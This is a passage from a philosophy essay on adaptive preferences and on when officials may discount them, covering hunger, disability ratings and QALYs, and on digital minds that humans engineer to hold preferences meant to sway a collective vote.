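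What counts as a central opportunity changes as societies grow richer, and this oddly affects whose preferences are reliable. If people in the sixteenth century were as malnourished as Sen's widows and equally content, Begon would treat their preferences as reliable evidence about sixteenth-century entitlements, but the widows' preferences as unreliable evidence about twentieth-century ones. She defends this on the grounds that only the widows were entitled to better health. However, her view implies that a group's preferences can stop counting as evidence on a question because other people's expectations have risen.

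Begon's reliance on experience is also open to doubt, because experience is usually good evidence about an opportunity but not the only kind. Suppose a stateless scholar has never been able to vote but has studied elections all her life. If she concludes that people can live well without voting, Begon's test excludes her opinion but includes that of a citizen who has voted once and never thought about the question.

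### Does adaptation explain anything?

These accounts pick out different preferences. The fox's preference fails Elster's test but passes Nussbaum's, while Jayamma's fails Nussbaum's but may pass Elster's. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

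Changing one feature of a case at a time supports this point. If the preference is still adaptive but its content is harmless, as with the former opera singer, the worry disappears. Now suppose that a wealthy woman with every opportunity reads a preacher's books, becomes convinced that women deserve lower wages, and takes a job at Jayamma's kiln to live by that conviction. Her preference did not adapt to anything, but people who object to Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay will probably object to hers too. Their objection seems to rest entirely on something other than adaptation, such as the discrimination or the harm.

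One possible reply for defenders of the concept comes from Eftekhari (2021). In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, he agrees that there is no consensus about what is wrong with these preferences, but argues that some involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind the preference. Yesterday, a fox might have said that he wanted ripe grapes and counted red ones as ripe. Today he still says that he wants ripe grapes, but he has quietly raised the standard so that red ones no longer qualify. If that is right, the flaw is in the adaptation itself. But this argument does not cover a widow who knows that she is hungry and has decided that her children should eat first.

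One could also question changing a single feature at a time, because this can miss how features work together. The opera singer shows that adaptation is not enough to make a preference troubling, and the preacher's reader shows that it is not necessary. But adaptation could still contribute when deprivation is also present. Khader's three-part definition combines features in this way.

For someone collecting preferences, the most useful reply is that adaptation can make people's answers poor evidence of their condition. Suppose half the men and half the women in a district are malnourished. Among the men, 90 per cent of the well-fed and 30 per cent of the malnourished say their health is good. If a man says so, the probability that he is malnourished falls from 50 per cent to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.90), or 25 per cent. Among the women, who are used to hunger, 90 per cent of the well-fed and 85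 per cent of the malnourished say the same. If a woman says so, the probability falls only to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.90), or about 49 per cent. Her answer provides almost no evidence because she would probably have given it whether or not she was malnourished.

Dorsey could accept the arithmetic and answer that the problem is unreliability, which pride or a badly worded question can also cause. That seems correct, and it leaves adaptation as a warning sign. A planner who finds that a preference has adapted should check for unreliability, harm or injustice, and discount the preference only if one of them is present.

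Power may also explain why some adaptive preferences are troubling. Cara Addleman's paper for the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Annual Conference 2026* considers republicanism, the view that people are unfree if they live under somebody else's unchecked power, even if that person treats them kindly. She argues that existing versions of republicanism either miss the injustice in adaptive preferences or reduce it to harm. She proposes the concept of "second-order domination", which exists when some groups have disproportionate influence over how such preferences form. She compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who stops citizens from dominating one another but dominates all of them herself.

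This makes the preference a symptom of an unequal relationship, which fits Jayamma's case better than a hidden flaw in her reasoning does. But it is unclear how a planner should treat such a preference when counting votes. Discounting the preferences of dominated people would further reduce what little power they have, so the more natural response is to reduce the influence of those who dominate them. Addleman's definition itself refers to adaptive preferences, so it presupposes some other way of recognising them.

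### Counting the lost option instead

Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, suggests that there is no need to filter adaptive preferences for at least one purpose, measuring how much freedom a set of options offers. In her example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government closes the medical schools. He then adapts and prefers farming.

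One simple measure of freedom counts how many of a person's favourite options each set contains. Before Bob adapts, his favourite is medicine, so the old set scores 1 and the new one 0. Afterwards his favourite is farming, which is in both sets, so each scores 1. Bob seems to have regained the freedom the government took from him just because he changed his mind. Some economists would avoid this by using the preferences a reasonable person might hold, but then somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable.

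Costella keeps Bob's actual, all-things-considered preferences but uses them to measure his freedom to express who he is. People do this partly by turning down alternatives they might have chosen. On her proposal, an option adds to this freedom if Bob can compare it with his favourite, is not indifferent between them, and does not rank it lower on every one of his concerns. She argues that an option someone has adapted to losing will normally meet these conditions. On the main philosophical accounts, including Elster's and Colburn's, adaptation does not change how a person ranks the options on each concern, though it may change how much weight they give each concern.

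Suppose Bob cares about helping patients and about working outdoors, and scores each job out of 10:

| | Helping patients | Working outdoors | Total before adapting (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Total after adapting (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Farmer | 3 | 8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Farming now ranks higher overall, but medicine still does more for patients, so Bob could still meaningfully reject it. The old set therefore contains two options that count and the new set contains only one, whichever preferences he has. A planner could count Bob's liking for farming at full weight in the sum and separately record the closing of the medical schools as a loss of freedom.

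The fox is a harder case for Costella. If he cares only about taste and truly believes that the grapes are sour, they are worse by his only standard and no longer count in the measure. Costella relies on Elster's view that such a fox would still take the grapes if he could reach them, and so never really stopped preferring them. That is plausible if the fox is fooling himself, but less so if he is convinced.

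Costella acknowledges a larger exception. In a conservative society, a woman may have learned to judge a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every standard she has. By Costella's measure, a ban on miniskirts would not reduce her self-expression, although it might well make her less free. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation and treats it as a separate problem, because oppression has shaped the concerns themselves. If Jayamma had learned to think that lower wages were right for a woman in every respect, her case would also be one of higher-order adaptation.

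## Discounting and paternalism

Suppose a labour inspector concludes that Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay is a poor guide to her interests. He could bear that in mind when he hears that nobody at the kiln has complained, give her opinion less weight when the village decides on wages, or overrule her and forbid her to work on those terms. Discounting covers the first two responses, but critics often take it as a threat of the third.

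### Doubting, down-weighting and interfering

Doubting someone's judgement about their own interests, reducing their say in a decision, and interfering in their life can each happen without the others. One of Sen's widows says her health is good although she is malnourished. A nurse who weighs her and doubts her answer has only formed a belief. A council that counted her vote against a new clinic at half strength would reduce her say, and a nurse who fed her against her will would interfere in her life. Voters often think their neighbours are wrong about their own interests, yet accept that each of them has one vote. The spectators who want to see the prisoner beaten should have no say in it, although nobody doubts that they would enjoy it. Health officials may quarantine a traveller whose judgement they trust completely.

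Paternalism means overriding a person's judgement for their own good. Doubting the widow does not override her judgement, so it is not paternalistic, though it may be arrogant or mistaken. Feeding her by force is clearly paternalistic, but offering her food is not, because she can refuse it.

A council that reduces the weight of a woman's vote against a clinic is being paternalistic if it does so because the clinic would be good for her. If it does so because her vote could deprive other women of a clinic, the reduction may be unjust, but it is not paternalistic. Reducing a vote can also do more damage than a single act of interference. If the council halved the votes of every woman who grew up hungry, those women would also lose half their say over the school and the wells, although nobody has shown that they judge those matters badly.

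### The case for letting officials judge

Officials cannot avoid the problem by taking everyone at their word. Begon points out in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that if people do not recognise their own mistreatment, others may conclude that nothing needs to be put right, since "no one complains". The clinic that treated everyone who reported poor health would go on treating far more men than women. An official who left that arrangement in place would still be making a decision about the widows, based on answers he had good reason to distrust.

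Goodin makes the most developed case for official judgement in "Liberalism and the best-judge principle", a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. Liberals traditionally hold that people are the best judges of their own interests. Goodin finds no version of this principle strong enough to rule out anyone else's judgement.

The strongest version of this view holds that a person is the *only* judge of their own interests, because nobody else has access to that person's mind. Goodin replies that people who appeal to their interests give others a reason to help them, and others can act on a reason only if they can assess it. Someone who knows how much a man values hiking can work out that he would benefit from living near open country before he says so himself.

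A more modest version accepts that others can judge a person's interests, but holds that people should decide for themselves because they alone will suffer from their mistakes. But mistakes often harm others too, as when a driver misjudges the distance while overtaking and also injures the people in the oncoming car. Another version appeals to personal responsibility. Goodin objects that this would justify making people judge their own interests even when they would rather let someone else do it, and that there are other ways to show self-respect.

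The remaining claim is the empirical one that people usually know their own interests better than others do. Goodin accepts this but describes three kinds of exception. People tend to assume that accidents will not happen to them. They also find it hard to identify with the pensioners they will become. Finally, they form adaptive preferences, which here means that someone who lacks the willpower to pursue a goal may decide it was never in his interests, as a smoker might after several failed attempts to quit.

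Goodin recognises that this does not mean anybody else would judge better. He thinks officials can judge better in these cases because they are free of the pressures that mislead the individual. They do not have to make excuses to themselves for the smoker's failure. They plan from statistics, so they know that some drivers will crash even if each driver expects not to. They also work for institutions that will outlive the people they serve.

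The argument is in some ways stronger for the widows than for the smoker. A woman who has always seen women eat last may judge her health by the women around her. Someone who has examined 1,000 widows and 1,000 widowers can see a difference that she could hardly discover from her own life. The official has better information here and does not need to be wiser than she is.

But the official, who has no need to rationalise the smoker's habit, may still not know what the smoker gets out of it. Officials are also not always disinterested. A ministry short of money, for example, would have a reason to believe that widows need very little. And as Goodin acknowledges, some goods cannot be secured by overruling people. Locke argued that forced worship saves nobody, because only sincere belief can. Similarly, making up with someone on a lawyer's advice does not produce much of a friendship.

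There is also better evidence of what the smoker wants than of what Jayamma wants. Goodin cites the World Health Organization's definition of addiction, which refers to trying and failing to stop. He treats the failed attempts as a sign of the smoker's deeper preference. As far as anyone knows, Jayamma never tried to get equal pay, so an inspector who says that she "really" wants it has much less evidence.

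### Whether elections can correct officials

Here too, Goodin relies on elections to keep officials in check. Adaptation weakens this safeguard because it affects the voters who are supposed to apply it. If the widows are content with poor care, a minister loses no votes by neglecting them and may lose some by spending money on a clinic they do not think they need. Elections therefore reward officials for satisfying preferences that, on Goodin's account, they should look behind.

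He could answer that voters will recognise the benefit once they have it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 widows support the clinic before it opens and 800 support it two years later. The added support may show that the clinic helped them, or only that they got used to it, as the 25 valley residents who came to like the lake may have done. With the clinic, unlike the lake, a doctor can check whether the widows are less malnourished. Where no such check exists, re-election is weak evidence that officials judged well, though the chance of losing office may still keep them from ignoring people altogether.

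### Asking what people would choose

The philosopher Harriet Baber questions whether officials need to discount these preferences. She argues against Nussbaum that most of the deprived people in the usual examples are badly off because they would rather live differently but cannot, or do not know that they could.

Like Khader's woman who risks infection to keep her home, Jayamma may only be choosing the best of her bad options. If she would rank equal pay above her present job, an inspector who discarded her preferences as adaptive would also discard the one that counts against the kiln. He would do better to also ask her about the options she lacks, and count her whole ranking at full weight. Begon similarly allows that people's choices and apparent satisfaction can be misleading when their answers about what they would choose in other circumstances are not.

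This probably deals with many of the standard cases, but not with someone who sincerely thinks lower pay is right for her. Baber answers that people who acquire a taste for bad conditions are typically still better off getting what they want, and that they are harmed by being unable to get something they, too, would regard as better. This is persuasive if Jayamma has come to enjoy carrying bricks, since moving her to a desk for her own good could easily make her miserable. It is less persuasive about her wages, because she would presumably find a use for the money whatever she thinks she deserves, and the other women at the kiln have a claim to equal pay even if she waives hers.

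Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference but objects to defining it as a lack of autonomy, because officials who believe that deprivation has damaged a woman's capacity to choose have an excuse to ignore whatever she says. If they believe only that one of her preferences is bad for her, she is still the obvious person to ask why she has it. Khader therefore treats suspicion about a preference as a reason to ask people about it again, since the conversation may show that the preference is sensible.

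Under this method, an agency that doubts a woman's preference asks her about it instead of giving it less weight or telling her what to do. But the two are not equals, and if the agency also hands out the grain, she may tell it what she thinks it wants to hear. The agency could reduce this pressure by first promising her the grain whatever she says. A ministry also cannot talk to every widow before it sets a budget. It has to speak to some and generalise to the rest, who may reasonably complain that nobody asked them.

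The economist Robert Sugden makes a more basic objection, that other people have no business replacing what someone wants with what they think that person has reason to want. His target is Sen, who assesses people's opportunities by the lives they have reason to value. Somebody has to decide which reasons are good ones, and Sugden fears that this allows a collective judgement to override individual desires. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash defends Sen by pointing to his emphasis on liberty and public discussion, which leaves little room for experts to impose a view of the good life.

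Qizilbash's answer is a good defence against the charge that Sen supports interference. It is less reassuring about down-weighting, because a free public discussion can also end with a majority deciding that some people's wants are unreasonable and should not count. But Sugden's position has a problem too, because if officials may consider only what people actually want, the health budget will reflect the widows' low expectations.

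### Respecting people whose preferences seem mistaken

A state can also fail to respect people without coercing them or taking away their votes. Terlazzo's *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (2014) discusses "recognition respect", which people deserve simply because they are persons. She divides it into two kinds. Primary recognition respect requires treating people as moral agents for whom it matters greatly to live by their own convictions. A government that forced an ascetic to live in comfort would violate it.

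A government might instead leave the ascetic alone, but adopt an official list of what makes a life human and treat preferences that conflict with it as having no value. Terlazzo argues that this denies him secondary recognition respect, and she thinks Nussbaum's theory has the same flaw. Nussbaum's theory satisfies primary recognition respect because it wants governments to provide opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. But Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences still depends on a view of the human good that some people reasonably reject.

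This explains why doubt can be insulting even when no one acts on it. But the demand for secondary respect must have limits. A government that enforces equal pay has to treat the belief that women deserve less as worse than the belief that they deserve the same.

Begon distinguishes evidence of well-being from evidence of entitlements, so the government can avoid insulting Jayamma when it rejects her belief as a guide to what employers owe women. Begon also blames people's circumstances, not their abilities, and thinks almost everyone has some preferences whose real causes they cannot see. That should make officials more modest too. Most people would resent hearing that their circumstances had distorted their judgement, especially from someone whose own circumstances nobody had examined.

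### How disabled people rate their lives

Disability is a hard test for all of these views because many non-disabled people regard paralysis or blindness as a tragedy, while many disabled people say that their lives are good. Officials should be cautious about believing them if they say this only because they have stopped valuing what they cannot have. But if they are right, discounting what they say would give less weight to the people who know most about the subject.

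Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent reported a good or excellent quality of life. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a more direct comparison from 1994. Among people with high-level quadriplegia after a spinal cord injury, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought they would say the same if they had such an injury. Gill was advising a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so the choice of studies is not neutral, but the gap is very large.

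Health economists find a similar pattern with the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire for describing states of health. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a near-universal finding that patients mostly rate their own health higher than the public rates the same states. Mental illness may be an exception. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* notes some evidence that people who have experienced mental health problems rate such conditions lower than others do.

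Part of the gap may come from the way researchers ask, since patients rate their own lives while members of the public rate a short description of a condition. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that measurement methods explained most of the difference, and designed an experiment to test this. Reviews of the evidence have also disagreed. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes one meta-analysis that found no significant difference between patients and the public, and a later, larger one that found a significant difference.

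Where the gap is real, it does not show who is mistaken. Healthy people tend to focus on what a condition takes away and forget what it leaves unchanged, which psychologists call a focusing illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains that patients can adapt by learning new skills, changing their goals, comparing themselves with different people or getting used to unpleasant experiences. Someone who has learned to use a wheelchair well has not deceived herself. Lowering one's goals is more debatable, because it improves a person's life if well-being consists in getting what one wants, but not necessarily if well-being depends on a list of objective goods.

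### Good lives, but lower ratings on average

Some writers go further and claim that disabled people are about as satisfied as everyone else. *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (Hiller, 2023) reviewed the research and found that this is probably false. A famous 1978 study, which many people remember as showing complete adaptation, included 29 people with spinal cord injuries. About a year after their accidents, they rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5, which is above the scale's midpoint of 2.5 but far below the 4.41 they recalled from before.

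Later and larger studies mostly agree. Richard Lucas compared people with their earlier selves, using surveys that followed them for years in Germany and Britain. In the German data, life satisfaction fell after the onset of a moderate or severe disability and did not recover over the five years he tracked. Even after he allowed for changes in work and income, it remained half a standard deviation below its earlier level. A study of 21 European countries found that disabled people reported lower emotional well-being in every country, though the gap varied a good deal.

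Much of this difference in well-being may be due to how societies treat disabled people. In a 2020 British study, social factors accounted for 73 per cent of it. Hiller doubts that they explain all of it, because pain and poor sleep also matter and no society could remove them entirely. He also points to studies of adults with spina bifida, a condition present from birth, which found no difference in life satisfaction. He stresses that most disabled people in wealthy countries report good lives, even if their well-being is lower on average.

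The lower ratings make the testimony more credible. If adaptation simply taught people to say that all was well, their answers should hardly change with their condition. The testimony of the women who were used to hunger was less credible for this reason, since they gave almost the same answers whether or not they were malnourished. In a large 1990 survey that Hiller discusses, 86 per cent of people with slight disabilities were satisfied with their lives, against 49 per cent of those with very severe ones. If a person is equally likely to belong to either group and says she is satisfied, the probability that her disability is very severe falls from 50 per cent to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.86), or about 36 per cent. For the women used to hunger, the corresponding fall was only about one percentage point.

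This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that disabled people cannot tell when their lives are going badly. But it does not prove that the ratings are accurate. Unhappy people may describe the same disability as more severe, and the pattern would look much the same if everyone raised their rating by a point out of pride.

### Barnes on discounting testimony

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to discounting for reasons that do not depend on these averages. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she defends the view that a physical disability is a "mere difference", which does not by itself make a person worse off. Her opponents can answer that disabled people who agree with her have adapted to a bad situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that this begs the question if the reason for calling the preference adaptive is that disability is bad for people,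 since that is what the two sides disagree about. Critics therefore need evidence that does not assume disability is bad.

Doctors could examine the widows and find malnutrition without first deciding whether to believe them. By contrast, someone who dismisses a blind woman's account of her life because she is blind can rely only on his own expectation of what blindness would be like, which focusing illusions and prejudice may have shaped.

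Barnes also draws on Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice. In a passage quoted in Liberal Currents' *Disability and Hermeneutical Injustice*, she explains that common assumptions about a group can make it hard for its members to understand or describe their own experience. This suggests that disabled people can understate their well-being, the opposite of the error that sceptics worry about. A man who has heard all his life that disability is a tragedy may blame his disability for unhappiness that comes from loneliness or a bad job. An official who corrected only the cheerful reports would make the total less accurate.

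Her argument has limits, however. Disabled people can judge from experience whether their lives are good, but many have never lived without their disability and so can't judge in the same way whether they would be better off without it. Hiller also criticises the studies Barnes relied on, and notes that Barnes later agreed her book should have dealt more fully with the evidence. One can therefore believe disabled people who say they live well without accepting that disability makes no difference on average.

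It also does not follow that disabled people never have adaptive preferences. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, which appeal to autonomy and to well-being, both rule out blanket claims that such preferences have distorted disabled people's views of their lives. He makes the same point against disability advocates who explain away the views of disabled people they disagree with. A woman in an institution who says she doesn't want to live anywhere else may have adapted, but the institution would be the cause, and people without disabilities adapt to institutions too.

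### Ratings in health budgets and hospitals

Health services have to turn these disagreements into numbers. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. Suppose that people with a certain condition rate it at 0.8 and the public rates it at 0.5. The table shows the value of ten years' benefit from two treatments:

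| Treatment | Using patients' rating | Using the public's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Curing the condition | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 |
| Keeping someone with the condition alive | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |

*Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs* reports the complaint that using patients' own ratings of their quality of life makes a cure look less valuable. Using the public's lower ratings instead makes saving a disabled person's life look less valuable. A general policy of trusting or discounting patients' testimony therefore helps them in one decision and hurts them in another. If officials switched between the ratings to get the result they wanted, they would no longer be measuring the value of treatment.

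There is also a democratic argument for using the public's ratings, which *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* mentions in describing a survey of four European countries. Disability weights guide how societies spend their resources, so the public should have a say in them. This is a reason to give patients' ratings less weight without calling them mistaken, and it is not paternalistic. But the argument is stronger for setting priorities than for establishing facts, because taxpayers' right to decide how much to spend on relieving paralysis does not make them good judges of what paralysis is like.

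A doctor who thinks a patient's refusal of treatment is adaptive may be tempted to override it. *First among equals?* (2022) argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between inappropriately adaptive preferences and ordinary autonomous ones, particularly one that clinicians could use. The preferences of people with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, illustrate why a doctor should hesitate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them would probably welcome a cure for spinal stenosis, a painful narrowing of the spine that often comes with the condition, but many would refuse hormones to make them taller. Someone who had resigned herself to her body would have little reason to accept one treatment and refuse the other.

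## Engineered preferences and the arguments for laundering

Poverty, illness and other people's expectations shaped the wants of Jayamma, the widows and the patients who rated their own health, mostly without anyone planning it. The 30 minds in the valley, by contrast, want the dam because somebody decided that they should, with the vote in mind. Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin were not thinking of such a case when they argued for leaving some preferences out, so it is an open question how far their arguments apply to it.

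### What makes a preference engineered

An engineered preference is one that a mind's maker deliberately gave it. Persuading a resident to support the dam, even dishonestly, does not engineer a preference, because the resident already existed. A preference that results from a training error is not engineered either, because the maker never intended it. The same goes for a liking for chess that one of the 30 minds develops later on its own.

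Parents can leave a child's inclinations largely to chance, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers may have no such default, because they have to train a digital mind on some objective and give it some set of preferences. If every such choice counted as deliberate, almost everything a digital mind wanted would be engineered. It seems better to call a preference engineered only if the maker specifically aimed at it.

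Many engineered preferences have nothing to do with collective decisions. People might design AIs with moral status to be willing servants, glad to make human lives easier. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales argues that this would violate the AIs' autonomy. He compares it with *Brave New World*, in which the state shows flowers to babies of a lower caste and then gives them electric shocks, because a love of nature would not keep the factories busy. But Bostrom and Shulman hold that it is not generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations, though some ways of doing it may be. If Bales is right, people should not make willing servants, but that does not settle how much the servants' wishes should count once the servants exist.

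The valley minds differ from the servants in why they were given their preference. The owner of a willing servant wants the chores done, and so would have given it that preference even if nobody were ever going to count it, whereas the 40 would not have given the valley minds theirs under that condition.

| Case | Did the maker aim at the preference? | Was the aim to change a collective decision? |
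|---|---|---|
| The 30 valley minds | Yes | Yes |
| Willing servants | Yes | No |
| Minds that want the dam because of a training error | No | No |
| Minds that want to uphold human rights | Yes | Yes |

The last row comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who suggest that humans could protect themselves by creating a supermajority of happy digital minds committed to norms that protect everyone. Many people would welcome these minds, but they belong in the same category as the valley minds because they would exist partly to settle later decisions.

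Mixed purposes make the category harder to apply. Suppose the 40 would have made 10 minds anyway to help run the dam, and would have given them a fondness for dams to make the work pleasant. They made the other 20 only for the vote. The valley would survive by 60 to 50 with 10 minds, but it loses by 70 to 60 with all 30. The minds are identical, so nobody can say which 20 are the extra ones. The community could give each mind a weight of one-third, which would save the valley by 10 votes. But it would need to know how many minds the makers would have made anyway, and for that it would have to rely mainly on the makers' own testimony.

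### A world without violet

Topan's *A World Without Violet* (*AI & Society*, January 2026) examines a closely related problem, beginning with pugs and bulldogs. Breeders selected them for short snouts, which leave many of the dogs struggling to breathe. Owners then feel obliged to pay for corrective surgery, an obligation the breeders created by producing such dogs.

Topan then imagines an AI that suffers intensely whenever it perceives violet. If the AI has moral status, lavender flowers, amethysts and purple paintings cause real harm, and people seem to have a moral reason to get rid of them. Topan calls this "moral hijacking", imposing new moral demands by creating beings with moral status and arbitrary aversions.

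The argument assumes that AIs can have moral status, that makers can choose what causes an AI to suffer, and that there is no easy remedy. Topan sets aside the obvious remedy, a filter that blocks violet, because it would frustrate legitimate aims the AI may have, such as understanding its surroundings as they are. Topan does not claim that present AIs suffer, so the conclusions are conditional.

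Violet is a deliberately mild example. In other versions, an AI feels pain when it encounters a particular political view or sees anything that is not a paperclip. An "extreme empath" suffers disproportionately when it observes small injustices.

Topan finds utilitarianism the most vulnerable theory because it adds up suffering across individuals. If 8 billion people would each lose 1 unit of happiness in a world without violet, and each AI would gain 2, then slightly more than 4 billion AIs would be enough to justify abolishing the colour. Social contract theories are more resistant, but still allow hijacking if it burdens humans little or benefits them enough. Kantian ethics offers the strongest protection, since it rejects cases that involve coercion, manipulation or violations of autonomy. It handles the violet case less well, because that case need not involve coercion. Virtue ethics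 recommends balancing compassion for the AI against resistance to manipulation, which is sensible but relies mostly on judgement. Topan concludes that every major theory is at least somewhat vulnerable.

The practical conclusions depend heavily on the maker's intention. Nearly all the theories condemn creating a new preference to coerce a population. But if AIs with acceptable new aversions come into existence by accident, Topan thinks people ought to relieve their suffering. The valley case combines the two situations, because the makers did something most theories would condemn and the minds exist anyway.

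It also differs importantly from the violet case, because the 30 minds want the dam but nothing so far implies that they will suffer without it. If the makers had designed them to suffer without it, a filter on preferences would do very little. Harsanyi's exclusion leaves even a sadist's wish not to suffer at full weight, and it would surely do the same for the minds. Suppose each of them would lose 1 unit through distress if the valley stayed as it is. Even if the community gave their wish for a dam a weight of 0, it would still have to count the distress, so the total would be 60 − 40 − 30 = −10, as before. The community could look for another way to relieve them, perhaps by offering to remove the aversion, but a maker who expects a filter on preferences has a reason to build minds that suffer.

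### Harsanyi's and Dworkin's filters in the valley

The 30 minds just want a dam. They bear nobody any malice and may be very fond of the 60, so Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences does not apply to them.

Applying the exclusion to the makers instead would not stop malicious makers from getting their way, because they could create more minds that do not share their malice. Suppose the 40 want the dam only to spite the people who walk in the valley. Harsanyi would leave out the makers' own preferences, and the valley would win by 60 to 30. But if the makers created 61 minds instead of 30, all of them friendly to the walkers and sincerely in favour of the dam, the dam would win by 61 to 60.

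To prevent this, Harsanyi would have to disqualify a preference because of its creator's motives, which would turn his content test into an origin test. His argument from goodwill does not clearly support that change. Goodwill towards the makers cannot oblige anyone to help them hurt the walkers, but a neighbour who wants the minds to have their dam is showing them goodwill.

The makers in the original case want cheaper electricity, so there is no malice to trace, and Harsanyi counts selfish wishes of that kind. If the 40 have done something wrong, it is closer to stuffing a ballot box than to cruelty, and Harsanyi's list of antisocial motives does not cover it. Leonard Nelson's wider category of illegitimate interests might cover it, but Harsanyi never found a satisfactory theory of those interests.

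Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences looks more promising, but it would still give the minds' makers the dam they want. If the minds would gain nothing from the dam themselves, their wish is only about what other people should have, so he would exclude it. But his filter also excludes people's altruistic and political preferences, including those of the 25 residents who want the valley kept for the walkers' sake. With both groups excluded, the dam would win by 40 to 35.

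The makers could also easily avoid the filter. If the minds' computers will run on electricity from the dam, each mind has a personal stake in it, like a household that wants lower bills. Counting only personal preferences, the dam would then win by 70 to 35, a much larger margin than the 70 to 60 it would have had with no filter.

### Designing around a content test

The problem with Dworkin's filter in the valley probably affects any content test that makers can read in advance. Shulman and Bostrom review the conditions that various theories say a preference must meet before satisfying it can add to someone's well-being. Some theories exclude malevolent preferences, and others exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A theory may also require that the holder endorse the preference, or that it come with ordinary signs of caring,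 such as stress, joy and focused attention. They conclude that a digital mind could probably meet such requirements. They were asking whether easily satisfied preferences could make a digital mind's life go well, but somebody manufacturing votes could design preferences to meet the same requirements.

Residents acquired most of their preferences before anybody wrote the test, and some of those preferences will fail it. A maker can start with the test and search for a preference that both passes and favours the dam. Suppose 10 per cent of the residents on each side fail and none of the minds do. That leaves 54 votes for the valley and 36 + 30 = 66 for the dam, so the total falls from −10 to −12. If a stricter test excluded half the residents on each side and still none of the minds, the total would be 30 − 50 = −20. Tightening the test therefore helps the dam as long as it excludes the same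 share of residents on each side and the makers can still produce preferences that pass.

Officials could keep the test secret, but then residents could not challenge it. Secrecy also might not stop the makers, who could create small batches of minds and see which votes changed the result.

A content test may still be worth having. It would stop anyone from mass-producing sadistic spectators to vote for the prisoner's beating, and a maker limited to decent preferences can do less damage. But Topan's extreme empath would pass almost any content test, because disliking injustice is admirable. The empath is a problem because it reacts so strongly, and a content test does not limit how strongly a mind reacts.

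### Faults within the minds' own wants

Three of Goodin's five grounds for laundering preferences involve a mismatch between a person's choice, or surface want, and their other wants. Someone who engineers preferences competently can avoid all three mismatches.

Goodin would disregard choices that misrepresent what people want, but the 30 minds know the facts about the dam and vote for exactly what they want. His objection would apply to them only if a careless maker had given them a false belief, such as that the undammed river will flood the town, instead of a basic liking for dams. If 11 of them lost interest when they learned the truth, the valley would win by 60 to 59.

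He would also disregard a preference that its holder explicitly wishes not to have. Minds that learned why they were made might well resent their fondness for dams, so it is worth asking them, and 11 that resented it would again be enough. But the maker can build in approval of the preference too. Bostrom and Shulman recommend, for the minds' own sake, that makers design and treat minds so that they are likely to approve of having been created. This is humane, but minds content with their origins may be less likely to disown the preferences their makers gave them.

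Bostrom and Shulman also warn against relying on such approval, since a maker could design a mind to approve of a miserable existence. It is reasonable to be equally suspicious when a mind endorses a preference its maker chose. But this suspicion does not show that the mind wants to be rid of the preference, and Goodin's ground for laundering requires that the mind actually want this.

The remaining ground of this kind concerns preferences that people do not acknowledge but that follow from their other wants, like the careless driver's implicit preference for staying healthy. People usually have enough conflicting wants for an official to find such a preference. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that makers may be able to design digital minds that are more internally unified than people are, so an official might not find one there.

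Even minds made to win a vote may want a rule against making more such minds. This preference would be harder to design away because it follows from their wish for the dam. They will get the dam only if their votes decide the matter, and if the 60 respond by making 100 minds that love the valley, the dam will lose by 160 votes to 70.

### An agreement among makers

Such a rule would be an example of Goodin's reciprocal forbearance. The idea applies to makers as naturally as to religious groups that would like to ban each other's worship, because every faction that can create voters endangers the others.

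Suppose two factions face a long series of votes. Winning a vote is worth 10 units to either faction, and each wins half the time, so each can expect 5 units per vote. Now suppose both can make minds, and each spends 4 units per vote trying to outnumber the other. If their chances stay equal, each can expect only 5 − 4 = 1 unit per vote. Both would be better off if neither made any minds. They can accept this without agreeing about the moral status of the minds or the merits of the proposals being voted on.

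A faction with a large enough advantage would refuse an agreement. If it expects to win the race with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* − 4 units from racing, which exceeds 5 when *p* is above 90 per cent. If racing uses only 1 unit, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. An agreement could therefore be harder to reach when copying minds takes few resources, unless the rivals respond by making so many minds that the race again uses a lot of resources.

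Like the secure majorities in Goodin's version, the faction with the most computers may have no self-interested reason to agree to a ban on making minds, whatever its size. A permanent minority might also refuse, because if the 40 lose every vote to the 60, the ban guarantees that they will keep losing. The ban appeals mainly to factions that expect to win some votes honestly and doubt that they could dominate a race to make minds.

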